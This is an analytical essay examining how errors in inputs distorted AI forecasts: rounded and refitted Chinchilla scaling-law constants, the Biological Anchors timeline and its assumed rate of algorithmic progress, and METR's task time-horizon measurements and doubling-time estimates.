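Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens correspond to a budget of 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP, so C / 6 is 9.8 × 10^22. With the printed constants, the best size is

G = (0.34 × 406.4 / (0.28 × 410.7))^(1 / 0.62) ≈ 1.34

N = 1.34 × (9.8 × 10^22)^0.4516 ≈ 32 billion parameters

The refitted constants give

G = (0.3478 × 482.01 / (0.3658 × 2085.43))^(1 / 0.7136) ≈ 0.12

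N = 0.12 × (9.8 × 10^22)^0.5126 ≈ 73 billion parameters

| Constants | Best size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Original fit before rounding | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refitted | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

Only the refitted constants give a model similar to the one DeepMind built. Rounding caused most of the poor fit to the data, but the early stop caused most of the difference in recommended size.

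Readers could also have detected the rounding error from the original paper alone. Its third method put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget at 40 billion parameters, but the printed formula and constants give 32 billion.

A developer who followed the printed constants would have wasted less compute than the table suggests, because loss changes little near its minimum. According to the refitted formula, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens performs as well as an ideally proportioned model trained with about 80% of the compute, so the mistake wastes about a fifth of the training compute. The smaller model is cheaper to run, which would offset some of that waste.

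### Forecasts that used the constants

When Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) announced their replication, they listed work that had relied on the original constants, including several of Epoch's own studies. Sardana and colleagues had used the constants to balance the cost of training a model against the cost of running it. Faiz and colleagues had used them to relate a model's carbon footprint to its loss, and Corrêa and colleagues had used them to choose the size and training time of TeenyTinyLlama, a small open model. Besiroglu and colleagues warned that many of these results might need revising, but they gave no revised results in the announcement.

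It also named "chinchilla's wild implications", a popular 2022 blog post by a writer called nostalgebraist, which used the constants to illustrate the idea that developers might be running out of training text. Gopher shows how the correction affects that argument:

| Part of Gopher's predicted loss | Printed constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| E, which no model can remove | 1.69 | 1.82 |
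| Limited parameters | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Limited data | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Total | 1.99 | 2.00 |

The two formulas predict nearly the same total loss for Gopher, so checking that total would not have exposed the problem. But the data term, the part of the loss that more text could remove, is almost half as large in the refitted formula. It is still larger than the model-size term, but by a factor of 2.6 instead of nearly 5. It also shrinks faster as text is added, so halving it takes 6.7 times as much text instead of 12 times. A shortage of text therefore still matters, but it raises the loss less than the printed constants imply, at least for a model like Gopher.

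Epoch's researchers had also used the constants to put an upper bound on the compute needed to train a model that could replace human researchers, apparently in their 2023 forecasting framework, the Direct Approach. How much the refit changes such a bound depends on how the forecaster defines the target. Suppose the model's loss must come within 0.05 of E, on the reasoning that E is the unpredictability that even a perfect imitator of human text would face. With ideal proportions of model size and training data, reaching that loss takes 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP under the printed constants and 3.6 × 10^26, or 45 times less, under the refitted ones. If effective compute grows 10x a year, that moves the forecast date 1.7 years earlier.

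If the target is instead a total loss of 1.80, the printed constants imply that reaching it takes about 10^26 FLOP. Under the refitted formula, the target can't be reached at any scale, because E is 1.82, which is already above it. The same correction can therefore make one forecast almost two years earlier and imply that another target will never be reached.

E is also the constant that people are most tempted to take literally, since it determines where the curve ends up. A forum post called *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* compares the long-run behaviour of two scaling laws and draws the Chinchilla curve as

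L = 1.69 + 514.5 / 10^(0.156c) + 560.2 / 10^(0.1512c)

where c is the base-10 logarithm of compute. If the model always has its best size, both extra terms must shrink at the same rate, because aα and (1 − a)β both equal αβ / (α + β). The post's two rates differ. They match 0.46 × 0.34 and 0.54 × 0.28, the products of published values that were already rounded. This barely changes the curve, but the floor of 1.69 does matter, because the curve spends its whole future approaching it.

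### What counts as a parameter

Before Chinchilla, developers mostly relied on a scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. In that law, the exponent a is 0.73. With a thousand times more compute, the recommended model size grows 155-fold under Kaplan's law and 32-fold with an exponent of 0.5. Kaplan's law and Chinchilla's were both fitted to real training runs, so for some years it was unclear why they differed so much.

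Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed schedule and measured losses partway through, before the rate had fallen. This made short runs look worse than they needed to be.

Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and corrected the set-up step by step. They traced its disagreement with Hoffmann's law to three other causes: the compute used by the model's last layer, which Kaplan had not counted; a warm-up phase that was too long for small models; and optimiser settings that didn't suit every model size. After fixing these, they got close to Hoffmann's law even without carefully lowering the learning rate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the older explanation, which attributes Kaplan's result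 to the early part of training runs.

Pearce and Song (2024) found that much of the dispute came from how N, the number of parameters, was counted. Kaplan had left out embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers that the network can process. These are a large share of a tiny model but a negligible share of a huge one. Pearce and Song used a fitted Chinchilla formula to generate training curves for models of the sizes Kaplan had used, then calculated the exponent a both ways. They got 0.51 when they counted every parameter and 0.78 when they left out the embeddings, which is close to Kaplan's 0.73.

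The model sizes (N) that Hoffmann and colleagues reported were also ambiguous. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the sizes of 50 of the models from their published dimensions. The results from a standard formula differed from the reported sizes for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. Replacing a 4 in the formula with a 5 reproduced 44 of the 50 reported sizes, but Hoffmann and colleagues had not specified such a formula.

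The discrepancy hardly mattered in this case. Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the law with each of the three sets of sizes, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. They then deliberately distorted the sizes. Multiplying every N by the same factor changes the recommended ratio but not its trend, because the fitted value of A changes to offset most of the error. Adding the same number of parameters to every model distorts the fit more, because it changes small models by a larger percentage. Adding or subtracting up to about 40 million parameters produced values of α from 0.20 to 0.48. Leaving out the embeddings causes the same kind of error, which is why it changed Kaplan's exponent so much.

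Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla's advice. That is reasonable for the rule of 20 tokens per parameter at roughly Chinchilla's scale, though they used Epoch's fitting code, so their work isn't a fully independent check of the replication. The advice is less certain for much larger models. At 10^26 FLOP, Epoch's refit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, which puts the best model size between 650 billion and 2 trillion parameters.

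### Parabolas that miss the bottom of the valley

The replication made the third method agree with the other two, but the second method has its own flaw, which *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes. The method fits a parabola, which is symmetrical, to a valley that is lopsided unless α and β are equal. The lowest point of the fitted parabola therefore lies slightly to one side of the true minimum, even when the data contain no noise.

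If the sampled sizes are spaced the same way at every budget, the recommended size is off by the same factor each time, so the exponent a comes out right and only the multiplier in front is wrong. For a formula with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, Czech and colleagues calculated an error of 0.3% when the sampled sizes run from half to twice the best size, and 4.1% when they run from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size. These values of α and β are the rounded exponents from 2022, which Czech and colleagues used for their "Chinchilla" test case two years after the correction. The refitted exponents are closer to each other, so the bias from lopsidedness would be smaller.

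Real experiments have other problems, such as samples that aren't centred on the best size. Czech and colleagues recovered the data for Meta's Llama 3 from a published figure and fitted it with both the parabolas and the full formula. For the largest Llama 3 model, the parabolas gave a token count about 60% higher than the full formula did. They estimate that this would waste 6.5% of a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million.

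Czech and colleagues also simulated the Llama 3 experiment with strongly off-centre samples, which accounted for a waste of only 0.2%. The rest must come from other features of Meta's data. After they removed the runs that were off-centre or formed too flat a curve, the two methods nearly agreed. The methods also nearly agreed after the same filtering of Hoffmann's data, but the waste at Chinchilla's budget was still 12.5%, down from 37.9% and far more than for Llama 3. The two methods can therefore agree on the exponent while recommending noticeably different models.

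### Equally good fits with different futures

A better optimiser finds constants that fit the data more closely, but other constants may fit just as well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) investigated how much such constants can differ. They fitted four sets of published training runs, including Epoch's reconstruction of Hoffmann's data, using the standard procedure, which starts the optimiser from thousands of initial guesses and keeps the best result. They then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well.

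For models with up to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the most pessimistic of these fits required 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic to reach the same loss, depending on the data set. That gap moves a forecast date by 1.1 to 2.2 years if effective compute grows 10x a year, and by 1.9 to 3.6 years if it grows 4x. Extrapolating that far is not unusual. The largest budget in Hoffmann and colleagues' second method was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and Chinchilla's was almost 200 times that.

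Part of this spread comes from imperfect optimisation. To measure that part, Mlodozeniec and Frei divided the space of possible constants into boxes and calculated the smallest fitting error that any point in each box could achieve. They discarded every box that could not beat the best fit so far and split the others into smaller boxes. This proves how close the final answer is to the best possible one, which the usual procedure does not do. The standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum.

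Better optimisation doesn't entirely remove the ambiguity. In an artificial data set, two fits within 1% of the minimum error still differed by a factor of 75 in the compute they required. Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for the most extreme fits, which may be less probable than those in between. But a forecaster can't tell how wide the range is from a paper that prints only one set of constants. That set can depend on the initial guesses and the optimiser's settings, and Mlodozeniec and Frei, citing Li and colleagues (2025), note that these vary considerably between studies.

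## Measurements carried to another domain: the Biological Anchors forecast

Researchers who misuse a scaling law for language models usually still apply it to language models, but two of the main inputs to the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s came from measurements of brain tissue and of programs that label photographs. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, posted the forecast as a draft report in September 2020. She estimated when somebody would build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In her announcement, she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux" and that many inputs weren't well pinned down.

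People relied on the forecast anyway. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, summarised the report on his blog, Cold Takes, and, with some caveats, called it the forecast he found most informative. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. Most discussion was still about the median. Cotra (2022) put it at about 2050, while Scott Alexander's long review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors* (2022), gave 2052 and his later retrospective gave 2053.

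### From a brain to a year

Cotra first asked how much computing the human brain does, and then how much training compute a neural network of that capacity would need with 2020 methods. Algorithmic progress lowers the requirement each year, while chips get cheaper and companies spend more. The forecast date is when somebody can first afford the training run.

Nobody knew the requirement, so Cotra used six rough analogies, or "anchors", and weighted them by plausibility. Astral Codex Ten gives these central values:

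| Anchor | Training compute in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Computation in one human childhood | 10^24 | 5% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Computation in all of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The horizon is how long a system must act before it can learn whether it did well. The weights add up to 90%, and according to Epoch AI, the other 10% allows for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

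The weighted average of the exponents is 33.2, almost the same as the anchor with a horizon of hours. The 10^36.5 that GATE took from the same forecast is about three orders of magnitude higher. Cotra put wide distributions around each anchor, so a weighted average of the central values need not match the middle of her combined result.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Estimates of the brain's computing power are much older than the forecast. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs do a similar job. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Moravec assumed that each one reports an edge or a movement about ten times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect one:

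1 million × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second

He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by 100,000 and got 10^14.

Anatomists had measured both organs and counted the nerve fibres. The 100 instructions describe the vision programs of the time, not the retina. The largest step, from retina to brain, assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per gram as the retina, and nobody had observed that it does.

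Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. One calculation behind it uses synapses, the connections between nerve cells:

10^15 synapses × 1 signal a second × 1 FLOP per signal = 10^15 FLOP/s

Researchers estimate the number of synapses by counting them in small tissue samples and scaling up. They have recorded the firing rates of only a small share of the brain's nerve cells. The last factor is an assumption about how closely a computer has to imitate a synapse. Carlsmith also considered estimates that scale up from the retina, including Moravec's, so his range isn't independent of the older figure.

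Cotra raised the central value to 10^16 FLOP/s because she judged that AI systems use computation somewhat less efficiently than brains. Part of her evidence was that DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program had about as much computing power as a honeybee and seemed about as impressive. Alexander wrote that he had no idea what this comparison meant. Cotra then assumed 10 FLOP per parameter, which gives 10^15 parameters, and used scaling laws to estimate the training requirement from that number.

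The simpler childhood anchor multiplies 10^15 FLOP/s by 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, to get 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 21 times as much compute. If that estimate is even roughly right, developers passed this anchor by 2023 without producing transformative AI.

### Six image classifiers

The figure for algorithmic progress began as a real measurement. Hernandez and Brown took six open-source image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the most successful classifier of 2012. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet itself. A curve through the six results has the required compute halving every 16 months, which is a gain of 1.7x a year. (The factor of 25 in their calculation of effective compute covers a shorter period, to 2018.)

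Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reprints the passage in which Cotra used this result. She also cited evidence from outside AI. The time commercial programs took to solve certain optimisation problems had halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, according to Cotra's colleague Paul Christiano. Cotra did not examine the survey in detail because it mostly covered other kinds of software.

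She then slowed the rate to one halving every two to three years. She reasoned that large groups of researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a system that doesn't exist yet, and that such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

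Each step was open and had a reason behind it. But the number in the model, about 1.3x a year, combined Hernandez and Brown's measurement for image classifiers with a discount that Cotra had chosen by judgement.

### 3.6x expected, 10.7x estimated

In his retrospective, Alexander asks why a forecast that was right about so much, including the importance of compute, now looks about twenty years too late. His figures come from John Crox's 2025 report card on a later model by Tom Davidson, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but on Epoch's figures it grew 10.7x.

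Cotra and Davidson expected *effective* compute to grow 3.6x, which is also Epoch's figure for growth in *physical* compute alone. Epoch's figure for algorithms is 3.0x. Cotra and Davidson expected about 1.3x from algorithms, so they must have expected about 2.8x from physical compute.

Alexander puts the distance to be covered at about twelve powers of ten. The date formula, with R = 10^12, shows how much each error mattered:

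| Inputs | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 2.8x | 1.3x | 3.6x | 21.6 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 3.6x | 1.3x | 4.7x | 17.9 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8x | 3.0x | 8.3x | 13.1 |
| Epoch's figures | 3.6x | 3.0x | 10.7x | 11.7 |

Counting from 2020, the forecast date moves from about 2042 to about 2032. Replacing the algorithmic rate alone accounts for 8.5 of the ten years. If Cotra had used the 16-month halving time without her discount, the forecast would have been 18 years from 2020. So the discount added about 3.6 years, and the difference between 1.7x a year for image classifiers and 3.0x a year for language models added another five.

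The median in Cotra's 2020 report, about 2050, is later than the formula's 2042 because she didn't assume constant growth. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then to double only every two years. Together with her other rates, that implies effective compute grows about 2.4x a year after 2025.

Alexander adds that Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 when Crox put Epoch's numbers into it. In Crox's calculation, Epoch's growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift to 2030 came from lowering the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, based on a rough guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks.

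### Why the brain figure mattered less

Critics spent much more effort on the anchors than on the algorithmic rate. Yet a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power has a limited effect on the forecast date. It changes the size of the network tenfold and, if training data grows in proportion, the training compute a hundredfold. That moves the date by 3.6 years at a rate of 3.6x a year, and by less than two years at 10.7x.

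An error in the brain figure could still matter. If the true value were at either end of Carlsmith's range, a factor of 100 above or below the middle, training compute would change by a factor of 10,000 and the date would move by about seven years at the slower rate, nearly as much as from the algorithmic error. But Cotra's wide distributions already allowed for large errors in the requirement, and her anchors extended far in both directions. As Astral Codex Ten points out, removing every anchor except the most plausible one barely changes the result.

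Marius Hobbhahn, whom Alexander quotes, objected that the model treated algorithmic progress as a single fixed value instead of a distribution. The model therefore looked more certain than it was, and gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those in today's typical forecasts. The blogger nostalgebraist had also noticed that the forecast's estimate of algorithmic progress depended on one paper about image classifiers, but mentioned it only in passing, in an argument about chip prices.

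Cotra published a spreadsheet that let readers change her inputs, so anyone could have looked for the weak point. In 2022, Alexander entered a faster rate of algorithmic progress, close to Hernandez and Brown's, but he also made chips improve more slowly, cut the maximum spending to a tenth, lowered economic growth and changed the weights. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes made little difference. Some changes pushed the date earlier and others later, so their combined effect couldn't show how much the forecast depended on any one input.

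### Would a better rate have changed the published date?

Alexander argues that one bad parameter can ruin a whole project. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested a different explanation, that social pressure had more or less settled the date in advance. If Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, the commenter argued, she would have adjusted some other input to keep the answer respectable. The commenter was accusing her of the motivated reasoning that most people do, not of deception.

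The evidence for this is that in 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040 and attributed the changes mostly to reflection and conversation "rather than updates from events in the world". The commenter found it suspicious that her thinking moved in the same direction as opinion around her, but noted that the revision came before ChatGPT's release, when opinion shifted most.

A reply, evidently by Alexander, defended her. He argued that she had little freedom to choose another rate, because the study she used was the only one available on algorithmic progress. Even if she had rounded its result in the other direction, he said, the date would still have been much too late.

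The second point holds up fairly well. If she had assumed a halving every 12 months instead of every 16, and kept her other inputs the same, the twelve powers of ten would take 16 years. That is more than five years sooner than under her assumption, but still over four years later than under Epoch's figures.

The first point is weaker. Cotra herself named Grace's survey, and the range she drew from it began at 13 months. Hernandez and Brown's paper also contained a faster result, for language. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites their finding that a 2017 translation model matched one from 2014 with 61 times less compute. That is almost 4x a year, which would have given 11.6 years in Cotra's model, practically the same as Epoch's figures. This higher number was available in 2020, though a careful forecaster had good reason to distrust a comparison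 of only two models, particularly one that spans the invention of the transformer.

The commenter also objected that Cotra's 2022 revision made about five changes that brought the date forward, and none of them was simply a faster algorithmic rate. A reasonable version of the 2020 model could therefore have produced an earlier date through its other inputs. Cotra had room to adjust the answer, but this doesn't show that she did. The commenter conceded that the idea is hard to disprove, and nobody has a record of which results Cotra saw before she settled on her inputs.

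### 10^41 or 10^45

The retrospective also contains a number that seems to have changed on the way. It puts the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP. The figure usually quoted is 10^41, including in Alexander's own 2022 review, which shows the calculation:

10^16 seconds × 10^20 animals × 10^5 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The first factor is how long animals with nerve cells have existed. The other two are calculated as if every animal were a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total. The retrospective describes the same anchor, also based on nematodes, but gives no calculation for its 10^45, so this larger figure is probably a mistake.

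For this anchor alone, a factor of 10,000 would delay the date by about seven years at growth of 3.6x a year. But the anchor has only a tenth of the weight, so the average requirement rises by less than half a power of ten, which delays the date by about 0.8 years. Alexander's argument about growth rates doesn't depend on the number, but anyone who quoted 10^45 as Cotra's upper limit would still be repeating an error.

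### Testing the 3x a year

Alexander writes that AI "actually got 10.7x better every year", as though somebody had observed it. The 3.0x for algorithms is an estimate, however, and Epoch based it on the work of Ho and colleagues. They did not retrain old models. They collected published results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, added 25 evaluations of their own, and found about 231 models with enough information to use. Then they fitted a formula like Chinchilla's in which parameters and data become more effective every year:

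L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is time in years, and a and b are the rates of improvement. If effective parameters double every T_N months and effective data every T_D months, effective compute doubles every T months, where

1 / T = 1 / T_N + 1 / T_D

The preferred version of the formula gives 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is equivalent to a yearly gain of 2.7x, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x. The rounded 3x leaves out this range, which would put the forecast date anywhere from 9 to 15 years away if physical compute grows 3.6x a year. Pooling the ten best versions of the formula gives a similar central value but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

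The central estimates, extended over the nine years from 2014, imply a total gain of about 22,000x. Ho and colleagues note that they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000x in their data. They also warn that developers adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

#### Selection bias

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines one way this could distort the result. The formula treats every developer in a given year as equally efficient, but some have better methods than others, and developers take their methods into account when they choose their budgets. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes their low losses to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use less data because good methods reduce how much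 they need, the fit overestimates algorithmic progress.

To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated losses for the dataset sizes and dates in Ho and colleagues' data, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume, so he cautions against taking these figures too seriously.

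He also made a rough comparison with experiments. The exponent for data, β, is about 0.37 in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of Chinchilla but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Correcting for this would lengthen a halving time of 8.4 months to more than six years, or a gain of only 1.1x a year.

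That correction is almost certainly too large. Ho and colleagues generally left out E, the part of the loss that no model can remove, so their exponent describes how the total loss falls, while the 0.37 describes only the removable part. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, limited data accounts for 0.13 of Gopher's total loss of 2.00, which gives an exponent for total loss of about 0.02. An exponent of 0.04 is therefore not surprising, even with no selection bias. Whitfill calls his comparison a first pass and notes that the two results could differ for many other reasons. He is still right that nobody knows the size of the bias, or even its direction.

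#### Retraining old designs

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose the budget and the method. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without certain innovations. Together, the innovations reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with the LSTM, an older design. This was smaller than the factor of 21.7 they would have got by multiplying the separate savings, because the improvements overlap. After adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, they could explain less than 100x at small scale, far below 22,000x.

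Most of the missing gain may come from scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extending these trends to a typical 2023 compute budget, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives a total gain of 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year. But the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the total depends on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap.

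Their comparison with the earlier estimate also has two sourcing problems. They give 22,000x as the gain from 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues gave it for the nine years from 2014. At the 2.83x a year they also quote, the gain over eleven years would be about 93,000x, so their experiments leave a gap of 28x, not 6.5x. They also credit Ho and colleagues with an estimate of 60x for the change from LSTMs to transformers. Ho and colleagues estimated 7.2x for the transformer, with an interval of 3.3x to 45.7x. Their paper mentions 61x, but as Hernandez and Brown's result for translation.

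More seriously, the rate depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that all use a mixture of experts. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers doesn't grow at all, because they are always twice as efficient. Cotra stated her requirement in terms of 2020 methods, which already included the transformer. A rate that gets much of its growth from replacing LSTMs is therefore the wrong one to apply to her requirement, even if it is a good estimate of progress between 2012 and 2023.

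#### From 1.1x to 60x

The next table applies the published rates to the same twelve powers of ten, with physical compute growing 3.6x a year throughout.

| Source of the algorithmic rate | Gain a year | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill's ninefold correction | 1.1x | 19.9 |
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3x | 17.9 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7x | 15.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation | 2.1x | 13.7 |
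| Ho and colleagues | 2.7x | 12.2 |
| MIRI, models that catch up | 60x | 5.1 |

Epoch's later discussion allows for changes of nearly a factor of ten in certain estimates and does little to narrow this spread. MIRI's 60x is a rate for catching up to the frontier, not for advancing it. Unlike developers at the frontier, those catching up know that the target is reachable and can train on text from stronger models.

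The 60x figure also fails a rough check as a long-run rate for the frontier. If effective compute had grown 216x a year (3.6 × 60) since 2020, it would have risen by the full twelve powers of ten by early 2025. Either it grew more slowly, or transformative AI needs a far larger increase.

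## Figures that outlive their instrument: task time horizons

Forecasts based on compute rely on a guess about how much compute a given ability requires. A newer kind of forecast avoids that guess by extending measured trends in what AI systems can do. The usual measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025.

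A time horizon is a measurement that relies partly on estimates. By 2026, the best models had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure well, but forecasters were still using growth rates derived from those tasks.

### From test results to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses about 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a tool for testing stock-trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes about eight hours.

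Skilled contractors did most of the tasks against the clock. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. (For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.) Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and METR recorded whether it passed or failed. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task of length t. The fit determines h and β. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of about 72 minutes.

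A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long the model works alone, and models usually finish much faster. The model is expected to succeed at about half of such tasks overall, but its chance varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

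The horizon also depends on which people METR times. On a small set of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A "month-long" task is a month's work for a capable newcomer, and someone who knows the project might finish it in days. The choice of people changes the horizons but not their growth rate, as long as the ratio is similar for short and long tasks.

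### Estimated times for the longest tasks

METR had human completion times for 148 of the 169 tasks in the 2025 paper and estimated the other 21. In January 2026, it released Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that experts set the lengths of 29% of these tasks because METR had no valid human measurement for them.

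Estimated lengths are much more common among the longest tasks. In its announcement of the new suite, METR (2026) reports that it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number with measured human times fell from six to five. The other 26 have estimated lengths. Tasks this long largely determine the horizons of the best models.

In a research note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry compared advance estimates of task length with later human times, using tasks that had both. He concluded that about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, while 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three.

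Errors of this size tend to inflate the horizons of the best models. The longest recorded task lengths are more likely than others to be overestimates, just as the highest score in a class probably includes some luck. Barry estimated the effect by adding extra noise to the task lengths, recording how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, this reduced the horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and for the best models Barry could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

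### The doubling time from 207 days to 89

METR estimates how fast time horizons grow by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against model release date. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). Toby Ord quotes 212 days for the same result in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Both round to seven months, the figure most people repeat.

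The January 2026 announcement compares doubling times for the old and new suites:

| Models released since | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two values in the top row match partly because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and used their old horizons in both calculations.

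Both a later starting year and the new suite shorten the doubling time. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Because GPT-5 came later, these changes make the trend line steeper, so some of the apparent acceleration between March 2025 and January 2026 came from changing the test. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and Costa found that the two suites' results don't differ by a constant factor.

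METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure but none for the 89-day figure. Kwa and colleagues had already warned that their fit to recent models was unreliable because it included only seven models.

The choice of doubling time matters a great deal for a forecast. A working month is about 167 hours, and METR says that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Getting from 16 to 167 hours takes

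log2(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

The last column of the next table counts from May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.4x | 700 days | April 2028 |
| 131 days | 6.9x | 440 days | July 2027 |
| 89 days | 17x | 300 days | March 2027 |

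Kwa and colleagues made a similar extrapolation in 2025. Their central date for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, or sometime in 2027 if the faster recent trend continued. For the slower trend, their paper gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 in the introduction but mid-2028 to mid-2030 in the discussion, so two people could cite it correctly and give end dates a year apart.

#### The March 2026 correction

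In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its program had penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The mistake raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. Correcting it reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Anyone who copies a horizon from the January announcement is using an uncorrected value.

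The correction has less effect on the doubling time. At 89 days per doubling, horizons double 8.2 times in two years. Lowering the last value by 20% removes about 0.3 of a doubling, which would lengthen the doubling time to roughly 93 days.

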